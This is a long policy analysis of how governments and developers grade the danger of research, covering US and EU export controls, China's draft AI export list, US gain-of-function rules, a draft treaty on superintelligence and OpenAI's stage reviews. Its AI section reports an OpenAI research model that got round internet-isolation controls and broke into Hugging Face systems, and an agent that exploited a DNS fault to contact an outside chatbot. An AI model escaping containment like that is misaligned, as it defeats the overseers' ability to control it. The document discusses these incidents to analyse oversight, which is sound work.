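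President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 adopted the panel's preference for openness but not its gray areas. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. In a statement held in the Reagan Library (1985), the White House promised that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government would classify the work, with no intermediate level of restriction.

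Physics Today welcomed the directive as a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive and its cover memorandum, warned of a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The directive also allows restrictions set by statute, which is the basis for export control. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, maintained that the directive excluded university-based fundamental research from export controls. But it also reported that Congress had moved control of all satellites, including research satellites and their scientific payloads, from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applies stricter rules for munitions. The Defense Department has nevertheless stood by the principle, and AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a memorandum on the subject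 to the military departments.

Freedom to publish is easier to check than maturity, since a university can read its contract to see whether the sponsor may withhold results, but it is a poor guide to danger. Publication makes a result available to anyone who might misuse it, so the exclusion exempts the results that will spread most widely. That was defensible when the main worry was a single rival state and the United States could hope to stay ahead by making discoveries faster. It is much harder to defend for a result that a small group could use to start an epidemic, because a scientific lead does not protect anyone from infection. The US government now controls some of that research through funding conditions instead.

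### Where readiness misleads

The EU's cut-offs have a different weakness, because readiness levels measure progress toward the intended product, not toward its misuse. The Commission's examples of research that could trigger export controls include extending the host range of lumpy skin disease virus, which infects cattle, to humans. The release for basic science could not cover the modified virus, because the virus is a good and not technology. But a written account of the work could look like basic science on the readiness indicator, however dangerous the virus already was.

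Machines raise the same problem in a milder form. Much of the work above level 4 makes a product reliable, safe and cheap enough for customers, some of which an attacker doesn't need. A drone that fails on one flight in five is too unreliable to sell, but someone who launched five would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.2⁵) that at least one would work, assuming the failures were independent. On the readiness scale, the drone would still be years of testing away from completion.

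Defenders of the cut-offs can reply that a crude public rule is at least predictable. A physicist at level 2 can expect the release to apply without having to imagine, or write down, how a terrorist might use the results. The readiness level is also checked last. Most research never reaches that step, because the good is not on the list or the paper does not contain the required knowledge, so a harmless technology is not restricted just for being mature. Applicants for EU research grants also know the scale already, so institutions do not have to invent their own.

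That reply is strongest at the ends of the scale. The Commission offers no general answer for levels 3 and 4, where a university team tests an idea in the laboratory. Researchers also have to choose the level themselves, and two honest teams could put similar chips at 4 and 5, with different legal results. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that users of the basic-research exemption still lacked clarity and consistency in applying it. Even the bottom of the scale fits the law imperfectly. At level 2, researchers formulate a technology concept, which sounds like a practical aim, and the legal definition of basic research excludes work directed mainly towards one.

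A sensible compromise would keep the cut-offs for most engineering, where a misuser would usually also need a lot of work to turn a laboratory demonstration into a weapon. A low readiness level should not count in favour of release for listed pathogens or anything else a small laboratory could use directly. The Commission could make that change in its guidance, since the legal definition does not mention readiness levels.

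### Research designed for both uses

SIPRI's main concern was a change in what European governments fund. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only research that focuses exclusively on civil applications. In July 2025 the Commission proposed that the programme's successor be allowed to support dual-use work, and in December 2025 a regulation opened one start-up fund to dual-use and military companies. Several governments want more research that is "dual-use by design", in which scientists consider and enable both civilian and military applications from the start.

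Research that is dual-use by design weakens the assumption behind the readiness rule. A readiness level of 1 or 2 used to be reasonably good evidence that nobody had a military use in mind for a project, but SIPRI points out that early research of this kind may already consider and enable a range of military uses. Such a project could still be subject to controls under the legal definition, because a project with an explicit military purpose is hard to describe as having no practical aim. However, an institution that looked only at the readiness level would treat it as exempt. SIPRI asks governments to clarify when the exemption applies to this research.

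SIPRI notes that a project does not automatically fall under export control because a dual-use programme funds it, and that such projects differ widely in "defence proximity". A military fund may pay for a direct battlefield application, while a civilian one may only require applicants to consider whether a military application exists. SIPRI suggests that funding agencies add export control questions to their application forms, and that governments consider listing some know-how that now falls below the thresholds. Both would help, but more questions will also mean more work for universities and institutes that already struggle to apply export controls. Héau (2025), a SIPRI researcher, warned that adding research-security requirements could worsen these difficulties. Spin-off companies may be the hardest to reach, because they are numerous and often have no parent institution to advise them.

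### China's draft list of AI technologies

China has proposed a different way of deciding which research results may leave the country. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, with 14 of the 40 prohibited and 26 restricted. The list was still a draft in early December 2026, although the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) suggests that the controls are in force. Only a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that both companies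 completed their registration within about a week and that the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

In an interview published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most entries in the draft have specific technical thresholds, as in the EU, and that products made with the technologies would not be covered by the controls. Some AI entries name a function. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. A technology that officials no longer consider advanced would come off the list.

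Other entries depend on a model's training data. The rules would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. This may protect state secrets, but it does little to measure how near a model is to a dangerous capability. A powerful model trained entirely on public text might be far more useful to an attacker than a small one trained on sensitive government records.

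The draft's rules on publication are looser than the EU's and stricter than those of the United States. The draft would not control AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted technology on the list would need a licence, but the ministry promises automatic approval almost as soon as the company files. In the EU, an equivalent release of controlled technology could require an individual licence. In the United States, a university's plan to publish a technology could be enough to exclude it from control.

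AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through programming interfaces. The ministry reasons that a technology export occurs only when restricted technology moves abroad, so it would also exempt apps and websites. This rule is workable for keeping Chinese technology in China, but it does less to prevent misuse, because somebody abroad could still ask a restricted model for help through an app, with only the developer's safeguards to stop them.

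## Gain-of-function and dual-use review in the life sciences

A committee reviewing an experiment on a virus must decide whether the experiment fits a description in a government policy, usually with no performance figure to check. The US government has written four versions of that description since 2012, and each draws the line between ordinary and dangerous research in a different place. The rules are conditions of federal funding, so they have little effect on a laboratory with only private funding.

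### From "directly misapplied" to "minor modification"

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), issued during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments, defined dual-use research of concern as work whose results "could be directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. The word "directly" limited the definition to research close to a dangerous use. If a misuser would still need to do a year of difficult laboratory work, a reviewer could argue that the definition did not apply.

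The policy did not define the word. To count, a project also had to pass two easier tests. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the bacterium that causes anthrax. It also had to produce, aim to produce, or be reasonably expected to produce one of seven effects, such as resistance to treatment.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) dealt with organisms that could cause a pandemic simply by escaping. It covered pathogens that an experiment had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were then likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted this definition in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed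 Research* (2017), and reviewed any project "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. Reviewers had to judge how likely a project was to involve such a pathogen, but neither document includes a test of how much work someone would still have to do to misuse the research.

A project in this class had to meet all eight of the health department's criteria. One was that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same question equally well. Another was that the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, presumably to exclude experiments that would create a dangerous virus unlike anything in nature and so teach little about preparing for a real outbreak. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt, even if they made a pathogen more transmissible.

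In May 2024 the U.S. government combined the two approaches. In its *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), Category 1 is dual-use research of concern, with "directly misapplied" in the definition changed to misapplied "with no, or only minor, modification". The new wording is easier to apply because reviewers can judge how much modification a result would need. It also covers slightly more research, since a result that needs a small change now clearly qualifies. The list of organisms also grew to include every pathogen in the highest risk group that US laboratories use and most of those in the next, though not HIV or the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

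Category 2 had no fixed list. It covered any project reasonably anticipated to result in a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever organism the researchers started from, as well as work with extinct pandemic viruses such as the 1918 flu. The guidance works through several real viruses:

- The original SARS virus has pandemic potential in its natural form. In the 2003 outbreak each patient infected about three others before controls began, and about one in ten died.
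- Ebola virus kills a larger share of patients, but it spreads mainly through contact with body fluids and no outbreak has become a pandemic. It would fall under Category 2 only if an experiment changed it significantly.
- The virus that causes COVID-19 had pandemic potential in early 2020 and no longer had it by May 2024, because people had acquired immunity and doctors had vaccines and treatments.

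The COVID-19 example means that a project can move further from the end capability without any change in the laboratory.

Institutions did not always preserve the distinction between the categories. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, a web page for its researchers, describes both categories with the "minor modification" test, although the government uses it only for Category 1. The page then gives the correct criteria for Category 2, but a researcher who read only the description might wrongly exclude from Category 2 a virus that could start a pandemic by accident, even if no terrorist could easily use it.

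Supporters of tighter oversight mostly liked the 2024 rules. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's policy, gave the rules an A minus and found them "a lot clearer and more specific" in many ways. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that more studies would need special review, but fewer than under a draft that scientists had feared. The rules took effect on 6 May 2025, and an executive order issued the same month began the process of replacing them.

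### What the July 2026 policy bars

The policy dated 20 July 2026 sorts research into three tiers. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes, with similar consequences, goes to a new independent board. Everything else can proceed once the investigator has attested in writing that it belongs to neither group. (A separate ban on work in "countries of concern", or with certain foreign institutions and individuals, depends on where and with whom the research takes place.)

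The seven outcomes are:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
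- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The 2012 policy listed the same seven effects in almost the same words, as one of its tests for review. In 2017 the health department used them as grounds for "extra care" in a review already under way. Under the 2026 version, they can make a project ineligible for funding. Both earlier versions counted the disruption of immunity only if it lacked a "clinical or agricultural justification", but the 2026 version omits that qualification.

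| Policy | Organisms | Words that set the distance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | "directly misapplied" | Agency review and safeguards |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" | Health department review before funding |
| 2024, Category 1 | A longer list | "no, or only minor, modification" | Agency review |
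| 2024, Category 2 | Any that could become an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and extinct pandemic viruses | "reasonably anticipated to result in" | Agency and department review |
| 2026, middle tier | Any biological agent | "could potentially result in" | Independent board |
| 2026, top tier | Any biological agent | "substantial risk of achieving" | No federal funding |

The type of organism studied now excludes very little research. The U.S. government defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or component of either that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. This seems to include bread mould. The policy therefore relies almost entirely on its condition about societal consequences to exclude ordinary microbiology. Its examples of such consequences are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm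 commodity. The release of hazardous information can also count.

The ban is also less absolute than it looks. The government writes in its introduction that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but in a footnote to the definition it tells readers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. The footnote has no obvious function unless that benefit can take a project out of the definition, in which case reviewers are still balancing benefit against risk.

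### One proposal, from investigator to board

Suppose a university team wants to find out why a vaccine against a cattle respiratory virus is becoming less effective. The team plans to grow virus samples from sick herds and test how well antibodies from vaccinated animals stop them. The virus does not infect people, and nobody intends to make it worse. But viruses mutate as they grow, and a new variant might evade the vaccine more completely. If it escaped, farmers could lose a lot of money.

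The investigator has to classify the project before applying. If the team aimed to produce a vaccine-evading virus, and the farm losses could be significant, the project would be ineligible. If experts would consider such a variant highly unlikely, the investigator could attest that the project belonged to neither group, subject to audit and penalties for a false statement. The investigator thinks the chance is small but real, and so reports the work as potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

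Under the 2024 rules, investigators had to identify the organism and the expected outcome, and the institution's committee then judged whether the threat was serious enough. A cattle virus that was not on the list would probably have needed no federal review. The 2026 policy also requires investigators to judge the consequences for society, which a virologist may have no training to do.

The institution's committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. Before the team submits its proposal, the committee and the investigator complete an initial risk-benefit analysis, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate.

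The funding agency then checks the classification and looks for hazards that the investigator missed. If it is considering funding the project, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. That plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to prevent banned research. Here, the team might agree to test the antibodies against single virus proteins, which cannot reproduce, and to grow whole virus only where that test is inconclusive.

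The agency sends these papers to the board, whose members are to cover fields from molecular biology to ethics and law enforcement. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security. It must check that the project does not meet the definition of banned research. The agency then decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the committee reviews the plan at least once a year.

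If the evasive variant appears anyway, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The project may have achieved a listed outcome, which would make it ineligible, even though vaccine developers might need to study that variant.

The single board is probably the policy's best feature. Under the 2024 rules, the agency that wanted to fund a Category 1 project also reviewed its risks. In 2017, OSTP had encouraged agencies to give reviews of pandemic pathogens to offices that did not report to the part of the agency proposing the grant.

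### How likely is "potential"?

Under the policy, "has the potential" requires a non-trivial likelihood in the eyes of relevant experts. This definition comes almost word for word from the 2024 guidance, which used it to explain "reasonably anticipated". The guidance added that the outcome need not be the most likely one or have a probability above 50 per cent. In its example, an experiment needed Category 2 review because experts thought it could possibly make a pandemic flu virus more transmissible, even though they expected it to weaken the virus.

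The middle tier of the 2026 policy, however, covers research that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome, rather than using the defined phrase. In ordinary English, that includes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Read literally, the tier would cover a vast amount of microbiology, because almost any microbe might acquire a dangerous mutation as it grows. The drafters probably meant the two phrases to be equivalent, which would also leave the board with a manageable number of cases. But another rule combines them by requiring investigators to halt funded work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Read strictly, that covers work with a non-trivial likelihood that it could potentially produce the outcome.

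The boundary with the top tier is just as unclear. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome leads to a ban and a non-trivial likelihood leads to a review, but neither term is defined by a number. If experts put the chance of a more transmissible flu virus at 5 per cent, one official could call that non-trivial and another could call it substantial, especially if the second also considered how many people the virus might kill. In 2024 both readings would have led to the same review, but the choice between them now determines whether an agency may fund the project.

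A project's rating can also depend on whether reviewers judge single experiments or the whole project. The definition excludes "experiments" in which an outcome is highly unlikely, while the investigator attests to an entire proposal. Suppose a project contains 50 similar experiments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a listed outcome. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. An investigator who judged each experiment separately could therefore honestly dismiss all 50 and still give the project the wrong rating.

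Agencies could settle much of the disagreement among reviewers by publishing numerical ranges. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which RAND's Meselson Center designed to help decide whether to release hazardous findings, reviewers score probability and impact on five-point scales and combine the scores in a grid. The scores would still be guesses, but reviewers who disagreed would know whether they disagreed about likelihood or harm.

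The policy contradicts itself on what the board can approve, and numbers would not resolve this. It makes middle-tier research "permissible" after review, but its definitions specify that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Read literally, the policy would let the board approve the cattle project only after changes had moved it out of the middle tier.

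### Work done only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The exemption ends when a proposal includes plans to make or modify such an agent in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. Instead, OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments.

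The exemption is consistent with the rest of the policy, which covers research "with a biological agent", since a computer file is not a biological agent. It also spares much harmless modelling from review, and many designs would fail in the laboratory. But the exemption works badly as a distance rating. A team that published a design for a more transmissible virus might have removed a difficult step for somebody else, yet the policy would treat it like a team forecasting demand for hospital beds. The government's definition of societal harm includes information hazards, but the exemption keeps reviewers from acting on them here.

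In an opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts who supported the 2024 policy called it the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science. They also wanted it to cover privately funded work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and they wanted rules for computational tools. The 2024 guidance offered only voluntary advice on computational work.

### Waiting for the board and the guidance

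The middle tier cannot operate until the board exists and the agencies have explained how to apply the policy. The deadline for setting up the board was 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy's date, and the deadline for guidance was 17 November, 120 days after it. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release on 28 July, which makes both deadlines eight days later. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, so some agencies may believe they have until January 2027. By early December 2026, neither the White House nor the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, appeared to have announced the board or the guidance.

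NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps flagged projects paused until both are in place. 科技导报's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, reports that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. In August, NIH published a draft biosafety policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), but it would replace the agency's older guidelines on genetically modified material and is not the guidance these researchers are waiting for.

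### A screen for funders

Funders outside government can use a different procedure. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit based in Washington, published NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, which combines lists with judgement. Funders apply it only to proposals that they have already shortlisted on scientific merit. For laboratory work, they begin by checking whether a project:

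- involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- would modify an agent so that it could cause large-scale harm
- involves an agent whose ability to spread or cause severe harm in people is unknown

If none of these applies, the funder makes only its standard safety and ethics checks. The US policy has no separate category for unknown agents. If a team collects an uncharacterised virus from wild animals and does not plan to alter it, the project may not involve any listed outcome, even though nobody can say how far the virus is from causing a pandemic.

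If a project meets any of the conditions, the funder assesses it in detail and considers the magnitude and probability of harm separately. Most of the questions about probability concern accidents. The funder checks, for example, whether the work could create infectious aerosols, how experienced the safety staff are and what record the institution has. The funder is therefore judging risk as well as distance from a dangerous capability, so the same experiment can pass in one laboratory but not in another.

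NTI would let research that could cause widespread human harm proceed only if the applicant can show that it will be safe and secure and that they have minimised the remaining risk. The applicant would also have to show that the research promises substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly, and that no safer research could achieve the same ends. Under this last condition, funders should consider whether the same money could bring similar benefits through quite different science, such as developing a vaccine instead of studying how a virus might become more transmissible. Basic research on a pandemic virus could easily fail the requirement for near-term benefits, even if the team never modified the virus.

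The two systems can therefore rank projects in opposite orders. The cattle project would pass NTI's initial screen, which considers only harm to people, but would go to a national board under the US policy. A study of an unmodified pandemic virus would need NTI's detailed assessment, but an attestation might be enough under the US policy. NTI has made no more progress than the US policy on computational work. It refers funders to other guidelines for now and promises a separate framework for biological design with AI.

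### Lists or outcomes

The new US policy is a smaller change than the shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach that the government describes. Category 2 already applied to any organism, and the new policy still relies on a list of outcomes.

The best argument for judging outcomes is that organism lists miss too much. The *Living Framework* cites the government's own biosecurity advisory board, which admitted that the rules before 2024 had captured only a small fraction of relevant work. Researchers may also start with a harmless organism and end with a dangerous one. The 2024 guidance conceded that its drafters could not anticipate every case and encouraged researchers to watch for hazards outside the list.

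The government's further reason for moving from review to prohibition is that the potential benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. More safeguards would not change that judgement. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the health department's assurance that it will keep supporting research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

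Lists are predictable because two committees can check the same list and get the same answer, and an investigator can check it before writing a proposal. Much of the criticism of the 2026 policy is about the loss of that predictability. Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 rules an A minus, complained that implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In 2025 the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had already relayed complaints from several experts that the wording of the executive order was vague and overly broad, but the policy kept most of that wording.

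Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and argued that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Little in the text supports that reading, since it explicitly allows the development of essential medical products, but vague wording could have that effect anyway. The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the categories were too broad, and one of its officers, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. That would reduce accidents but would not stop anyone from misusing published results. In Infection Control Today, the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill, and the new board's independence is a reasonable answer.

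Tuberculosis shows how the two approaches differ. Doctors need to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, and making an agent resistant to treatment is a listed outcome. But the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 rules dealt with this by leaving the bacterium off the Category 1 list. Under the 2026 policy, someone must judge for each project whether the resulting strain could do significant harm to society.

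Reviewers can best use a list to clear routine projects quickly and an outcome test to catch hazards that nobody foresaw. The 2024 rules came close to this. HIV was not on the Category 1 list, but a project that made it spread far more easily could still have fallen under Category 2. The agencies could restore much of this approach in their guidance by naming the organisms and routine procedures that normally need only an attestation, and working through real cases as the 2024 guidance did. The cattle-virus team might then get its answer in an afternoon instead of waiting for a national board, which could take 90 days.

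## Review of AI research projects

In AI, most formal risk assessment begins after a developer has trained a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how companies specify in advance which abilities would be intolerably risky without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background create and use a biological weapon. The companies then test their models for those abilities. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without a model's help, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

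In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

A grade like this comes late, because a model can do harm while researchers are still developing it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that during a test in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got round the controls meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release that model, so a review held only before release would never have examined it.

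### A treaty that restricts research

The most ambitious scheme for grading research itself is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone.

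Article VIII restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. A better algorithm for training general-purpose models would count as an advance. A method for training large models on thousands of scattered home computers would threaten verification even if it made the models no more capable, because inspectors expect to find forbidden training by tracking large stocks of AI chips. The restrictions would first cover certain machine-learning research, and the coalition could extend them to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

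The article divides restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and would have to prevent "prohibited" research by anyone in their jurisdiction. Safe AI built for a particular application, such as a self-driving car, would be exempt. The coalition's technical body would decide whether a project is restricted and, if so, in which class. That body would be subordinate to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China.

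A reviewer applying Article VIII would give more weight to what a project is working toward than to how close it is to a dangerous capability. Research that improves training could count as restricted even if superintelligence were decades away. Similarly, the US policy of July 2026 bars work that aims to create a mirror organism, however remote success may be.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They begin their case for it by citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and developers could then train it without approval or monitoring. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to police consumer computers.

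Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such jump. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, so limits on computing power would not cover it.

Critics can object that nobody can sort general research by danger in advance. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, and a reviewer could reasonably have classed their project as a safe, specific application. The same idea later helped AlphaFold 2 predict the shapes of proteins, so a reviewer who had foreseen the danger and stopped the project would also have held back a valuable tool for biology. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the field has no reliable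 way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They take this as a reason for cautious limits, but it also means a research board could not know which papers mattered.

The objection defeats any plan to pick out the few dangerous papers. It is weaker against Article VIII, because a reviewer would only have to judge whether a method makes general models more capable or cheaper to train, and researchers often measure that in small experiments. Such a review would raise a great many false alarms. Scher and colleagues hope the harm outside AI will be negligible, which seems optimistic because many other sciences use the same methods.

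The exemption for specific applications is the draft's weakest point, since a translation project can produce a general method. Another part of the draft suggests a remedy, which is to have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, for example from a published list. If the technical body applied the same condition to exempt projects, a team building a self-driving car could use known methods freely and would need a ruling only for a new one. No government has adopted the draft, and the draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

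### Worksheets, impact statements and publication rules

AI researchers had already tried milder ways of rating projects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a worksheet for researchers writing safety papers. They explain how their work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They also have to describe a way the work could hasten dangerous AI.

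That is close to asking for a project's marginal contribution, and it exposes the problem that a technique may make a model's answers more truthful only by making the model better at everything. Some authors attached completed sheets to their papers, but this remained voluntary, and the sheets depended on authors arguing against their own work.

Conferences had more power because they could make a form compulsory. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist, in which negative impacts were one item among many. Neither form included a grade, and authors filled them in after finishing the research.

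In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In effect, the company crudely re-rated the model's danger at each stage. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, so a company's silence about a method is weak evidence that anyone rated it dangerous.

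### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more formal system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and the safeguards around it. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of what changes at each step:

| Move | New exposure | Main checks |
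|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it; replays of past coding sessions; filters against misuse |
| From staff use to release | Many more users and tasks, including people who want to cause harm | Further safety tests and automated attacks; outside testing of the most capable models; a review of warnings raised during staff use |

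Each move, such as the one to staff use, may leave the model's capabilities unchanged. The reviewer is rating what the model can access and who can use it, which is closer to rating risk than to rating distance from a new ability. OpenAI considers the move to staff use a large change in danger because the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build its products.

The company gives three reasons for strict controls during research as well. Research models haven't completed the safety training that precedes release. Researchers may also run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training, a model takes huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. OpenAI therefore trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and monitors everything they produce.

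An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much depends on those controls. An OpenAI agent working on a search task in training found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If a reviewer had classed the project as contained, a single configuration error could have made that rating wrong.

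Neither gate determines whether a training project should begin. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for training runs would come closer to doing so, but the company calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Companies have also made such decisions case by case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

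Most of the people who carry out OpenAI's stage reviews work for the company. An internal safety advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard.

### A limit set by perplexity

OpenAI has also suggested a number that every developer could use to decide when to stop. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast body of text, and that later methods mainly make use of what it has learned.

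The calculation is simple. A model reads a text it has not seen before, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are *N* of them, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity is 0.92, and its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers also call log-perplexity the "loss", and training consists largely of reducing it.

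OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a test set drawn from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A gap of 0.1 between a model and some limit would take less than eight months to close at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

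Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

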